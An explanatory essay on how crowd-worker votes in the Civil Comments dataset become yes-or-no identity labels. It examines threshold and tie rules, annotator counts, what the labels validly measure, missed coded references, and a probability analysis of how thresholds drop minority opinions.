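# Identity labels from crowd votes: what they measure, how the threshold is set and which opinions are lost

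## How annotators' votes become an identity label

An identity label records that a text mentions a demographic group, such as women, Muslims or people with a disability. Researchers need many labeled texts to test whether a language system treats writing about one group differently from other writing. They usually get the labels from crowd workers, who read texts on an online platform and tick the groups they see mentioned. Much of the research on bias in toxicity classifiers, the programs that flag abusive comments, relies on one such dataset, Civil Comments. Turning the workers' ticks into the yes-or-no labels used in published results involves several choices that users of the data can easily overlook.

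One of the comments reads: "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark made of ten datasets, prints it as a sample of the training data. An *annotator*, a person who labels texts, sees the comment without the earlier comment it may be answering, according to the dataset page of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project. The questions cover gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability, each with a fixed list of options. The options include "Black" but not "LGBT", so the annotator has to translate "LGBT" into "Homosexual" and "Bisexual" under one question and "Transgender" under another, and may tick all three or only the one that comes to mind.

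Suppose that six annotators answer. The votes below are made up, but the arithmetic is that of the real data.

| Option | Ticks out of six | Annotator share | Label under "at least half" | Label under "more than half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| Homosexual | 5 | 0.83 | yes | yes |
| Transgender | 3 | 0.50 | yes | no |
| Bisexual | 2 | 0.33 | no | no |

The *annotator share* is the number of annotators who ticked a group divided by the number asked about that text. *Aggregation* combines several annotators' answers into one value. A *soft label* keeps the share, or the whole spread of answers. A *hard label* is a yes or a no, so the user has to pick a *threshold*, the share at or above which a text counts as mentioning the group. *Majority vote*, taken strictly, keeps the answer that more than half of the annotators gave. A rule of "at least half" also lets ties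 pass, which is why the two rules disagree on "Transgender" in the table.

The two annotators who ticked "Bisexual" hold a *minority opinion*, meaning that fewer people gave their answer than the threshold requires. They need not belong to any social minority. The hard label omits their answer, while the soft label records it as 0.33. *Disaggregated annotations* keep each annotator's answer separately, with or without facts about the annotator.

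An identity label in itself carries no information about who wrote the comment. Koh and colleagues say they want a classifier that does not link mentions of being Black with toxicity, whoever the writer is. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, use the same data and call the variable "identity disclosure", which suggests that commenters revealed something about themselves, but the annotators never judged whether they did. The label also does not identify the *target group*, the group that a hostile text attacks. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which also analyses Civil Comments, leaves out comments that refer to two identities within one category, because toxicity in a comment labelled "Female" may be aimed at somebody else. *Construct validity* is how far a measurement captures what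 its users say it measures, and an identity label can have high construct validity for one use and low construct validity for another.

### Why researchers collect the labels

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the labels to test toxicity classifiers. The team worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a public classifier called Perspective API. They defined toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Classifiers had learned to associate toxicity with the names of groups that people often attack, such as "gay" and "muslim", so a harmless sentence containing one of these words could get a high toxicity score.

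To find this fault, a tester needs comments that mention the group and comments that do not. Earlier tests generated these comments from templates. In slides hosted by Data Council, "I am" followed by an identity word makes a non-toxic example, and "I hate" followed by the same word makes a toxic one. Borkan and colleagues used 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, covering 50 identity terms. Such a set needs no annotators to label identity, because whoever fills in the template knows which identity word was used. But the sentences are very simple and cover only the terms that somebody thought to list.

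Real comments remove that limit, but someone has to identify which groups each comment mentions. Borkan and colleagues used human annotators for this. Searching for listed words would have taken less effort, but they argued that people catch references that a word search misses, such as "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in any god". They did not measure how much the human labels improve on a word search, and named this as a question for further work.

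A tester uses the identity labels to divide the comments into a subgroup, those that mention a given group, and a background, then compares the classifier's scores on the two. Toxicity rates already differ with the group mentioned. Borkan and colleagues report that 8.00 percent of all comments are toxic, compared with 13.68 percent of the 53,429 that mention women and 28.38 percent of the 10,997 that mention homosexual people. These counts depend on the share of annotators required to label a comment as mentioning a group, and a different threshold would move comments between the subgroup and the background.

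### The questions, the options and the sample

The comments come from a commenting plugin, also called Civil Comments, which ran on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. When the service closed, it left its public comments in an open archive. Jigsaw added the toxicity and identity labels and in 2019 used the data for a machine-learning competition on the website Kaggle.

For identity, annotators answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", with a matching one about race and ethnicity, and for each they selected every identity present from the list. In the list that Borkan and colleagues print, every question has an option for "other" besides the groups it names:

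| Question | Groups named |
|---|---|
| Religion | Atheist, Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim |
| Disability | Physical; learning or intellectual; mental illness or psychiatric |
| Gender | Female, male, transgender |
| Race or ethnicity | Latino (also Latina or Latinx), Black, white |
| Sexual orientation | Bisexual, heterosexual, homosexual |

The printed list has 23 options, including the five "other" options, but the released data have 24 identity columns. The extra column is "asian". The paper's own results include that group, so the list probably omits it by mistake. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) repeats the row on race or ethnicity with the same omission.

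Borkan and colleagues, who do not present the list as complete, say they balanced coverage against what crowd workers could label accurately and the need for enough examples of each group. Annotators were not asked whether a comment mentions age or social class, so a comment about pensioners can have a share of zero in every column.

Annotators rated all of the roughly 1.8 million comments for toxicity but only about 450,000 for identity. TensorFlow's version has exactly 448,000 comments rated for identity, with 405,130 in the training split, 21,293 in the validation split and 21,577 in the test split. Koh and colleagues have the same total but divide it differently.

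Jigsaw chose only some of the 448,000 labelled comments at random. References to most groups are rare, so annotators working through random comments would have spent much of their time ticking nothing. Jigsaw therefore selected some comments with models built from earlier rounds of identity labelling, so that annotators would see identity content often. *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters* (Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) reports around 250,000 random comments and about another 250,000 that Jigsaw found through model predictions and word matching. These rounded figures add up to rather more than the 448,000 that carry labels. Because of this selection, the proportion of labelled comments that mention Muslims, for example, is not an estimate of how often readers of those news sites wrote about Muslims. Jigsaw used human annotators to catch phrases that a word search misses,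 but comments containing those phrases were less likely to enter the selected half unless the models were good at recognizing them.

### How many people answered

Jigsaw later released the individual answers. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues report 2,597,365 identity annotations of 405,159 comments, all from the training data, by 4,592 annotators. On average, each comment had about 6.4 annotators and each annotator labeled about 566 comments. The toxicity file is much larger, with 15,855,266 annotations of 1,804,874 comments by 8,899 annotators, or about 8.8 per comment.

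Later descriptions often give a different number. Koh and colleagues write that at least 10 crowd workers reviewed each comment for toxicity in the original dataset, and that the identity annotations were made "similarly". But the comments labeled for identity had an average of only 6.4 identity annotators. The toxicity claim is also wrong for at least one comment, the first in the training data, which had four toxicity annotators according to the metadata reproduced in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*.

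Other accounts fit the files better. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, TeBlunthuis and colleagues, and *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) all report "up to" ten annotators per comment. VentureBeat, reporting on the release of the individual answers, put the range at 3 to 10. "At least 10" looks like a mistaken reversal of "up to 10", though it is true of some comments, which went to far more people, even thousands. Jigsaw attributes this to "sampling and strategies used to enforce rater accuracy", an explanation Marchiori Manerba and colleagues call very vague. If any of those heavily annotated comments are in the identity file, they raise its average of 6.4 identity annotators per comment, and the ordinary comment had fewer.

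With so few annotators per comment, one vote can change the share considerably, by 25 percentage points with four annotators and by 10 with ten. A share of 0.5 can mean two votes out of four or five out of ten. The data include a column with the number of identity annotators for each comment, so users can treat these cases differently. The Hugging Face card has an entry for who the annotators were, but it is blank.

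### From shares to yes or no

The released identity columns hold shares of annotators' votes, from 0 to 1. Every hard identity label in the literature on Civil Comments therefore comes from a rule that someone chose after the release.

Google, Jigsaw's parent company, taught that an identity label applies when at least half of the annotators chose it. Its *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019) has readers look up comments for which all, exactly half and none of the annotators ticked "male", then marks each identity as True when its share is 0.5 or more. In mlebench, OpenAI's collection of Kaggle contests for testing AI agents, the grading code for the Kaggle competition also turns toxicity and identity shares of 0.5 or more into 1.

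Only nine of the 24 identities are included in that score: male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues say that an identity had to appear in more than 500 comments to be included. That threshold must apply to only part of the data, presumably the test sets. In the full set, Borkan and colleagues count 2,499 comments on transgender people and 1,291 on heterosexual people, yet neither group is among the nine.

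Google's conversion also labels comments that no identity annotator saw. Their identity columns are empty, and the code turns empty cells into False, as the tutorial notes. For example, the first training comment includes the phrase "would you want your mother to read this", which an annotator might well have ticked as a reference to women, but its identity annotator count is zero. After the conversion, it has the same label as a comment that ten people read and did not tick as mentioning women.

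Comments that never went to identity annotators can make up most of a background group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) applies a threshold of 0.5 to identity shares, draws 200,000 of the 1.8 million comments, and places 18,217 of its 20,000 test comments in a background group with "no identity mentioned". About 78 percent of the original training comments never went to identity annotators, and the group sizes suggest that the study kept them. Borkan and colleagues count 10,997 comments on homosexual people, or 0.6 percent of all comments, so a random test set of 20,000 should contain about 122. The study's test set has 129. If the study had drawn only on comments with identity annotations, the expected number would be around 540. By this estimate, about 15,500 of the 18,217 background comments are there because annotators were never asked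 whether they mention a group, and an unknown number of them do.

WILDS avoids this problem by keeping only the 448,000 comments with identity annotations. Koh and colleagues describe their rule as majority vote and note that one could binarize the identities differently. Strictly, a majority is more than half, which would exclude the ties that Google's code includes, but the paper does not state what happens to a comment at exactly 0.5. TeBlunthuis and colleagues, who convert shares into "the majority view", don't state this either. The omission matters only when a comment has an even number of annotators, since an odd number can't tie.

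Koh and colleagues then merge the finer labels into eight identities, because some groups were too small to measure accuracy reliably. The eight are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. The LGBTQ label is 1 if any of five original labels is 1: homosexual, bisexual, other sexual orientation, transgender or other gender. "Other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist with the original "other religion". Asian and Latino are not among the eight, but they count towards an additional label that covers any identity.

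In the WILDS description, the threshold comes before the merger, and this order affects the outcome. If two of the six annotators of the bicycle licensing comment had read "LGBT" as "Homosexual", two as "Bisexual" and two as "Transgender", each share would be 0.33. None would reach the threshold, so the merged LGBTQ label would be 0 even though all six annotators saw the reference. Merging first would give a label of 1, but it requires the disaggregated annotations, because the same three shares could also come from two annotators ticking all three boxes while the other four ticked none.

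Other sources pool the labels by category. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators Example Colab*, a tutorial on measuring bias, groups identity terms under headings such as gender and sexual orientation at a threshold of 0.5. One comment in it has "female" under gender and both "heterosexual" and "homosexual" under sexual orientation, so the finer labels remain visible inside the category. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) uses broader groups, such as a "race" group that combines white, Asian, Black, Latino and other race. It also warns that the labels are noisy and incomplete, and that some comments in its "non-religion" group still mention religion. *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (2024) likewise uses three groups: religion, race, and gender and sexuality. With groups this broad, a test for racial bias compares comments that mention any race with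 comments that mention none, and it can miss a classifier that errs only on comments about Black people.

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) compares the shares for "female" and "male" instead of setting a separate threshold for each. It assigns each comment to the group with the higher share and discards it if the two shares differ by 0.5 or less. The higher share must therefore exceed 0.5, so the rule discards a comment that exactly half of the annotators marked as female and none marked as male, which Google's rule would have kept. It also discards a comment that every annotator marked as mentioning both women and men, because the difference is zero. The study's training table lists 42,523 comments, 24,969 of them female and 17,554 male. In these comments one gender clearly dominates, so they are a narrower class than comments that mention women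 or men.

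## Whether the label measures what it is used for

Whatever rule a study applies to the annotator shares, an identity label shows only that enough annotators saw a reference to a group. Researchers have also used it as a sign of whom a comment attacks, who wrote it and which communities it concerns. Even in ordinary comments, though, the group mentioned may not be the group attacked, the author's own group or a community the comment concerns.

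### Four meanings of identity

A text can mention a group, attack a group, come from a member of a group, or deal with a subject that affects a group without naming it. The table below applies these four meanings of an identity label to real comments. Koh and colleagues quote the comment about businesses, and *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs* (Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, 2022) quotes the rest. The entries are readings of the texts, not annotators' votes.

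| Comment | Mentions | Attacks | Author's group | Affects without naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses." | Christians | No demographic group | Christian, by the author's own account | Nobody the text reveals |
| "The Congressional Liberal Black Caucus is unfit to serve." | Black people | Black politicians, perhaps for their politics | Unknown | Nobody the text reveals |
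| "The only snowflakes I see are the insecure white supremacists and the Nazi pansies." | White people | White supremacists | Unknown | Gay men, through the insult "pansies" |
| "abortion for pregnancy due to rape is necessary though" (the end of a longer comment) | No group by name | Nobody | Unknown | Women, and anyone else who can become pregnant |

Civil Comments annotators recorded only which groups a comment mentions. A comment that defends gay people against an insult can therefore get the same label as the insult. Reyero Lobo and colleagues nevertheless call the labeled groups "toxicity targets". In *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) distinguished mentioning a group from targeting it when they labeled abusive tweets. Under their guidelines, abuse of "Christian Conservatives" counts as targeting conservatives, although the phrase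 also mentions Christians.

Koh and colleagues use the groups a comment mentions, rather than the groups its author belongs to, because commenters are often anonymous. They describe bias based on the author's group as a related but distinct problem, and cite evidence that language software works less well on African-American English, even at identifying a text's language. A comment about bus fares in that dialect would have no race label, so a test built on identity labels could not show that a classifier treats its author unfairly. Such a test needs information about authors. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (2020) provides it by inferring each author's attributes from the user profile instead of the tweet, but this inference introduces errors.

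Treating every mention of an identity as a disclosure of the writer's own can lead readers to misinterpret a correct number. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call their variable "identity disclosure". They found that Perspective API wrongly marks comments as toxic more often when the comments have a race or ethnicity label, with a correlation of 0.121. That result holds if the variable is read as "mentions race". The researchers also use the data to illustrate a question about how the likes a comment receives relate to toxicity and disclosure. An answer would not show how readers reward people who reveal their own race, because many of the labeled comments may be about somebody else's.

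*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used the identity labels, together with models that detect mentions of the two groups, to draw 8,500 comments that mention African Americans and 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people. It treats these comments as a proxy both for writing about the groups and for "community-specific discussions". The label fits only the first use, because comments by outsiders arguing about gay people get the same label as comments by gay people talking among themselves. This difference can decide whether a comment is hostile. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out that members of a group may reclaim a word that is a slur elsewhere, and annotators who cannot see the author have to guess whether the author is a member.

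A "Black" label indicates that enough annotators saw a reference to Black people in the comment. If a classifier gives harmless comments with that label higher toxicity scores than harmless comments without it, the classifier handles mentions of Black people differently. Jigsaw collected the data for this comparison. The difference in scores does not show that the classifier treats Black commenters worse, or that the labeled toxic comments attack Black people. The absence of a label supports even fewer conclusions, because a comment can matter a great deal to a group it never names.

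### What the list of options covers

Even as a record of mentions, the label can be incomplete. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, divide construct validity into parts that a user can check separately. One part, content validity, is how fully a measurement covers what it is supposed to measure. For identity labels, this depends heavily on the fixed list of options.

The "other" options keep some references from being lost, but they group different identities together. A comment about Sikhs and a comment about Zoroastrians both belong under "other religion", so nobody can use the column to test whether a classifier is biased against Sikhs. Some identities also don't fit neatly into the categories. "Jewish" appears only under religion, though a comment may concern Jewish ancestry. An annotator who reads "Mexicans" has to decide whether the writer means an ethnicity, which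 has an option, or a nationality, which has none. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023), which describes a large lexicon of identity terms built at Google, puts race, nationality and ethnicity into one category because the distinctions between them vary across cultures.

Other researchers define identity groups so broadly that Civil Comments has no box for most of their cases. Parent and colleagues include professions, political parties, political movements and the inhabitants of a city or country. One of their examples of abusive language is "Liberals are so pathetic!", which targets an identity group under their definition but fits none of the identity boxes in Civil Comments.

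A longer list of groups would not fully capture identity. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a single measurement is unlikely to capture all of a construct that people understand in several ways. Researchers can therefore report results for comments that mention the listed groups, but should not describe the remaining comments as free of identity, a limit they often ignore.

### Ambiguous words and coded terms

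A label can also capture things it should leave out. This is a problem of discriminant validity, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) sums up with the question "What else is the measurement capturing?" The usual example is the word "black", which may refer to a group or a color.

Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, show that software has trouble with words that have several senses. They searched Reddit by keyword for posts about six social distinctions, then used a trained classifier to remove posts that used the keywords in irrelevant senses. Annotators checked 200 of the posts kept for race and judged 51 percent irrelevant, compared with 5.5 percent for age. The search had picked up posts about chess games, black-and-white pictures and the television character Walter White. Further filtering and a retrained classifier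 brought the race figure below 10 percent.

People who read the whole comment should recognize references to a group much better than a keyword search does, which is an advantage of the Civil Comments labels. The labels are weaker on coded terms, which only some readers connect with the group they refer to. Word lists have the same weakness. Klu and Sethi's lexicon has more than 15,000 terms, but they name "temple", "same-sex marriage" and "kinky hair" as kinds of reference it does not yet cover.

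Experts also sometimes disagree about what a coded term refers to. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat "snowflake" as a derogatory term connected with gender and sexual orientation. In the guidelines of Parent and colleagues, it refers to liberals or Democrats. An annotator who ticks no group for "snowflake" has made a mistake only under the first reading.

### A search for missed references

Reyero Lobo and colleagues tried to find out how often annotators of Civil Comments miss references to gender and sexual orientation. Their first example is the comment "Its a mental order called gender dysphoria, and who is we?" Gender dysphoria is a distress that many transgender people experience. The annotators took the comment to be about mental illness, and none of the ten connected it with LGBT+ people. The comment names a condition rather than a group, but Borkan and colleagues wanted human annotators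 because they expected people to recognize phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which doesn't name a group either. By that standard, the annotators missed a reference.

To look for more such cases, the team used an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how concepts relate. It has 14,280 entries on gender, sex and sexual orientation, including more than 200 slang terms. The team sorted the 448,000 labeled comments into gender, sexual orientation, religion, race, disability and no group, and counted a comment towards a category if at least half of its annotators chose one of that category's labels. Disability was the smallest category, with 5,559 comments, so they drew the same number from each of the others. In this balanced sample, 18,948 comments had no label for gender or sexual orientation.

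The method then works in three steps:

1. Software finds the ontology's concepts in each comment and adds the broader concepts to which they belong.
2. For every concept, it compares how often the concept occurs in the gender and sexual orientation samples with how often it occurs in the other four. The concept "gay", for instance, occurs in over 80 percent of the sexual orientation sample and in no more than 20 percent of any other.
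3. The comment's score is the average of these differences over all the concepts in it. A positive score suggests a reference to gender or sexual orientation.

A second version of the score, which uses only concepts under gender, sexual orientation and similar headings, flagged 571 comments. In total, the team reports 575 references that annotators did not identify, or 3 percent of the 18,948.

That percentage mixes references the annotators missed with other kinds of error. The totals imply that the version using all concepts added only four comments, and the four that the team print for it show different problems. The comment on the Congressional Black Caucus got a positive score because the only concept the software found in it was "serve", which is slightly more common in the gender and sexual orientation samples. The team acknowledge this failure. They also count "hon" as a transphobic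 slur, but in "Most liberals are white hon" it is more likely short for "honey". The annotators did miss "pansies", a homophobic insult, although the software also flagged "snowflakes" in the same comment. The last comment contains the word "gay", and four of its ten annotators ticked "homosexual", so they had seen the reference but were too few to meet the requirement of one half.

The 571 other comments look more promising, but they are also mixed. The team print three of them. One discusses whether gender dysphoria is a delusion and how to support a person in transitioning, so it clearly refers to transgender people. Another complains about "LGBTQ, Gender neutrality", and it is hard to believe that annotators did not notice this. Their votes may have been split among several options, as could also have happened with the bicycle licensing comment, but the team give no vote count. The third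 is the comment on abortion, which the software flagged through concepts such as pregnancy, parenthood and rape. Abortion affects women, but the comment does not name them, so it counts as a miss only if the label is supposed to record affected groups. The annotators were asked about groups "referenced in the comment".

The 3 percent therefore combines references that annotators did not recognize, references that they saw but the threshold discarded, subjects that affect an unnamed group, and false alarms. Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not report having people check the 575 comments, so the size of each part is unknown. The figure also does not estimate a rate for Civil Comments as a whole, because the balanced sample gives comments on disability as much weight as comments on religion. The team say the true number of misses could also be higher, because the score falls when a comment contains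 concepts typical of other groups. The study does establish that clear misses exist, and that all the annotators of a comment can make the same one.

### What agreement between annotators proves

All ten annotators agreed that the gender dysphoria comment had nothing to do with LGBT+ people. Their agreement is evidence that the label is reliable, meaning that ten more annotators from the same pool would probably give the same answer, but not that the label is correct.

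Borkan and colleagues state that their bias measures assume reliable labels, and they offer "high rating redundancy", many annotators per comment, as protection. Redundancy helps when annotators occasionally miss a reference that most of them recognize. If each annotator independently has an 80 percent chance of ticking the label for a plain reference, at least half of six annotators will tick it 98 percent of the time, and at least half of ten will do so more than 99 percent of the time. But when most annotators don't recognize the reference, adding more of them makes a wrong label more likely. If only one annotator in ten knows a coded term, at least half of six annotators will tick the label about 1.6 percent of the time, and at least half of ten will do so about 0.2 percent of the time.

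Borkan and colleagues report no agreement figure for the identity questions, so any comparison has to come from other data. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

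A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Hemmatian and colleagues had two trained annotators judge whether Reddit posts were relevant to a social distinction. A post counted as relevant if it referred to, or implied something about, a person or group in terms of that distinction, even in passing.

| Distinction | Posts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
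| Ability | 1,476 | 98.2% | 0.960 |
| Sexuality | 1,493 | 93.6% | 0.871 |
| Age | 1,485 | 90.6% | 0.812 |
| Race | 1,498 | 92.6% | 0.784 |
| Skin tone | 1,885 | 93.4% | 0.725 |
| Body weight | 1,475 | 89.6% | 0.690 |

For race, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 66 percent of the posts. The annotators achieved 78 percent of the possible improvement over chance.

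Kappa can mislead when nearly all texts get the same answer. In a later check of 100 posts about age, the two annotators agreed on 98 and still had a kappa of zero, because almost every post was relevant and chance would have produced the same agreement. The same problem arises in Civil Comments, where most identity options are rare and the usual answer is "no". Annotators will agree on nearly every comment when asked whether it mentions Buddhists, but this shows very little about whether they recognize the comments that do.

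The ISAAC figures show that people can agree well on whether a text concerns a social group. But the annotators were trained, judged one distinction at a time and saw only posts that contained a keyword. They mostly had to decide whether a known word was used in its group sense. A coded term missing from the keyword list could not bring a post into the sample, so the high kappas are not evidence of agreement on such terms.

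Parent and colleagues set a harder task, using 798 tweets that earlier researchers had classed as implicitly abusive, without profanity or slurs. Five annotators with a background in linguistics decided whether each tweet abused an identity group, which group it was, and whether the tweet referred to it explicitly or implicitly. They discussed general problems between rounds but labeled the tweets independently. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.540 for the kind of abuse and 0.591 for explicit or implicit reference.

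Many of the worst disagreements came from missing context. One tweet, which begins "But But But we need more gun control right?", is evidently a reply. Different annotators labelled it as abuse of an identity group, as another kind of abuse, and as not abusive. Annotators of Civil Comments also read replies without the comments that prompted them.

Aggregation also left some labels missing. By majority vote, 395 tweets abuse an identity group, but only 375 of these have a label for explicit or implicit reference. The other 20 probably lack one because the previous question had only a narrow majority and the votes on this one were split.

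These kappas do not apply to Civil Comments. Deciding whom a tweet abuses takes more interpretation than deciding whom a comment mentions, but the Civil Comments crowd workers had a long list of options and did not settle hard cases through discussion.

### Where labeling is easy

A user of the labels can object that these problems affect only a small share of comments. Most comments that refer to women or Muslims contain the word "women" or "Muslims", so annotators can label them correctly without an ontology. The tweets that Parent and colleagues studied are good evidence for this. They chose tweets in which the abuse was implicit, but even so, 350 named the abused group explicitly and 25 did not.

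Klu and Sethi compared the human identity labels in Civil Comments with labels produced by matching the comments' words against their lexicon. Simple matching, without filters, reached an F1 score of about 91 percent. F1 combines the share of the software's labels that agree with the human ones and the share of human labels that the software finds. Agreement between two different ways of measuring the same thing is evidence that both measure it, which is called convergent validity. Filters meant to exclude other senses of a word reduced the agreement because they also removed genuine references.

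The labels also produce results that fit what people already know. Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective API was most likely to overrate the toxicity of comments about groups that people often attack online, such as Black, gay and Jewish people, and least likely to do so for men, Christians and Asian people. The objection holds for comparisons between large groups that commenters usually call by their ordinary names.

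However, the more closely a word search reproduces the human labels, the less the human annotators have added beyond what the search finds. The 91 percent is probably also somewhat too high. Jigsaw used models to preselect some of the labeled comments, which may have favored comments that name a group outright, and Klu and Sethi's lexicon covers only three broad categories: race, nationality or ethnicity; religion; and gender and sexuality. Their software did worst on the first of these.

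To test difficult comments, Klu and Sethi picked 337 on which their techniques performed differently. At least five people annotated each comment, marking the identity words and choosing one of the three categories. Without help, their agreement was only about 0.40 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that corrects for chance differently from kappa. It rose to 0.76 when software highlighted possible identity terms. Annotators who answered a survey rated the ease of the unaided task at 2.25 out of 5.

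Even if such comments are few, they can matter a great deal to a small group. Borkan and colleagues count 2,499 comments that mention transgender people. Suppose annotators missed a reference to transgender people in one of every thousand remaining labeled comments. The "transgender" column would still be right for 99.9 percent of the 448,000 comments, but it would miss about 446 comments, or 15 percent of those that refer to transgender people. If most of the missed comments are coded, a bias test for this group would mainly use comments that name it outright, and a classifier that misjudges the coded ones could pass.

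## What the threshold does to the label

When only a few annotators recognize a reference, the threshold determines whether their ticks change the label. The label also depends on how many people answered and whether any of them happened to understand the reference. A simple probability model shows how large these effects can be.

### The chance of passing

Suppose that a comment refers to a group through a coded term that one annotator in ten knows. Those who know the term tick the group with probability 0.9, since even they sometimes overlook a box. The others tick it with probability 0.2, because the rest of the comment gives them a hint. The numbers are invented. An annotator picked at random then ticks the group with probability

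*p* = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

Let *n* annotators answer independently, and let *k* be the number of ticks the threshold requires. For a threshold *t*, *k* is the smallest whole number that is at least *t* × *n*, so a threshold of one half requires five ticks out of ten. The chance that the comment passes is the binomial probability of *k* or more ticks:

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*.

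C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* annotators tick the box. The rest of each term is the probability that those people tick it and the others don't.

A threshold also has to keep out comments that have nothing to do with the group. Suppose that an annotator ticks the box on such a comment with probability 0.02, through a slip or a misreading. With ten annotators, the formula gives these results:

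| Ticks required out of ten | Coded reference passes | Unrelated comment passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 53.4% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 ("at least half") | 10.4% | 0.00007% |
| 6 ("more than half") | 2.9% | almost never |

At a threshold of one half, the label misses nine out of ten of these references. Requiring three ticks instead of five recovers about half of them and mislabels fewer than one in a thousand unrelated comments. Requiring a single tick recovers nearly all of them but also mislabels almost a fifth of the unrelated comments, so for a rare group the false labels would far outnumber the true ones.

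Two comments that use the same term in the same way can also get different labels because different people read them. About 35 percent of the coded comments go to groups of ten in which nobody knows the term, and only 3 percent of those comments pass a threshold of one half. If two of the ten know the term, a comment has a 17 percent chance of passing.

### How the number of annotators changes the label

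The next table shows the chance that the coded comment passes for each number of annotators from 3 to 10, the range VentureBeat gave for Civil Comments.

| Annotators | Ticks for "at least half" | Chance of passing | Ticks for "more than half" | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 17.9% | 2 | 17.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 29.6% | 3 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6% | 3 | 12.6% |
| 6 | 3 | 20.2% | 4 | 4.9% |
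| 7 | 4 | 9.1% | 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 14.3% | 5 | 3.8% |
| 9 | 5 | 6.6% | 5 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.4% | 6 | 2.9% |

Under "at least half", the comment passes almost three times as often with four annotators as with ten, although the text and the pool of annotators are the same. The chance of passing also rises and falls as the group grows, because only an even number of annotators can tie. A fifth annotator raises the requirement from two ticks to three and cuts the chance from 29.6 to 12.6 percent. A sixth leaves the requirement at three and raises the chance to 20.2 percent.

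Most of the passes in this example are ties. Of the 10.4 percent of comments that pass with ten annotators, 7.5 percentage points come from comments with exactly five ticks. If a study reports a "majority vote" without explaining how it handles ties, readers can't tell whether it would accept 10 percent of such comments or 3 percent. Users could also set tied comments aside or ask one more person, but they can't get an extra vote from the released shares alone.

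When a comment has few annotators, the share of ticks can also take only a few values. With four annotators, it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so every threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5 requires two ticks. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes nothing for these comments. For a comment with ten annotators, the same change lowers the requirement from five ticks to three and raises the chance of passing from 10 to 53 percent. With three annotators, a threshold of 0.3 requires only one tick, and an unrelated comment passes 5.9 percent of the time. A single threshold for the whole dataset is therefore much stricter for some comments than for others.

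A user can reduce this problem with the released count of identity annotators, either by setting the required number of ticks separately for each number of annotators or by keeping only comments that enough people read. In *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) instead used weighting to train models that predict which groups a social media comment is directed at or about. They weighted each training comment by the square root of its number of annotators, so a label from nine people counted three times as much as a label from one. This limits the influence of labels from few annotators but does not correct them. For evaluation, they went back to hard labels by majority vote.

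### Condorcet's theorem and shared ignorance

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about collective decisions in 1785 that explains why more annotators help with plain references and hurt with coded ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of being right, greater than one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group, for odd sizes, and approaches 1.

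This is because two people added to an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the majority was ahead by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. Across all such cases, the chance of correcting a wrong majority and the chance of overturning a right one are in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*. If *p* is above one half, corrections are more likely than new mistakes, so each added pair improves the result. If *p* is below one half, each added pair makes it worse. For the coded comment, where being right means ticking the box and *p* is 0.27, two more annotators are 2.7 times as likely to overturn a correct label as to fix a wrong one.

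The few annotators who know the term do not change this. Condorcet assumed equal ability, but *OpinionRank* (2021), a paper on extracting correct labels from unreliable experts, describes an extension by Owen, Grofman and Feld that only requires average ability to exceed one half. In the invented pool, the average exceeds one half only if more than 43 percent of annotators know the term. Below that share, adding annotators makes the "no" more certain.

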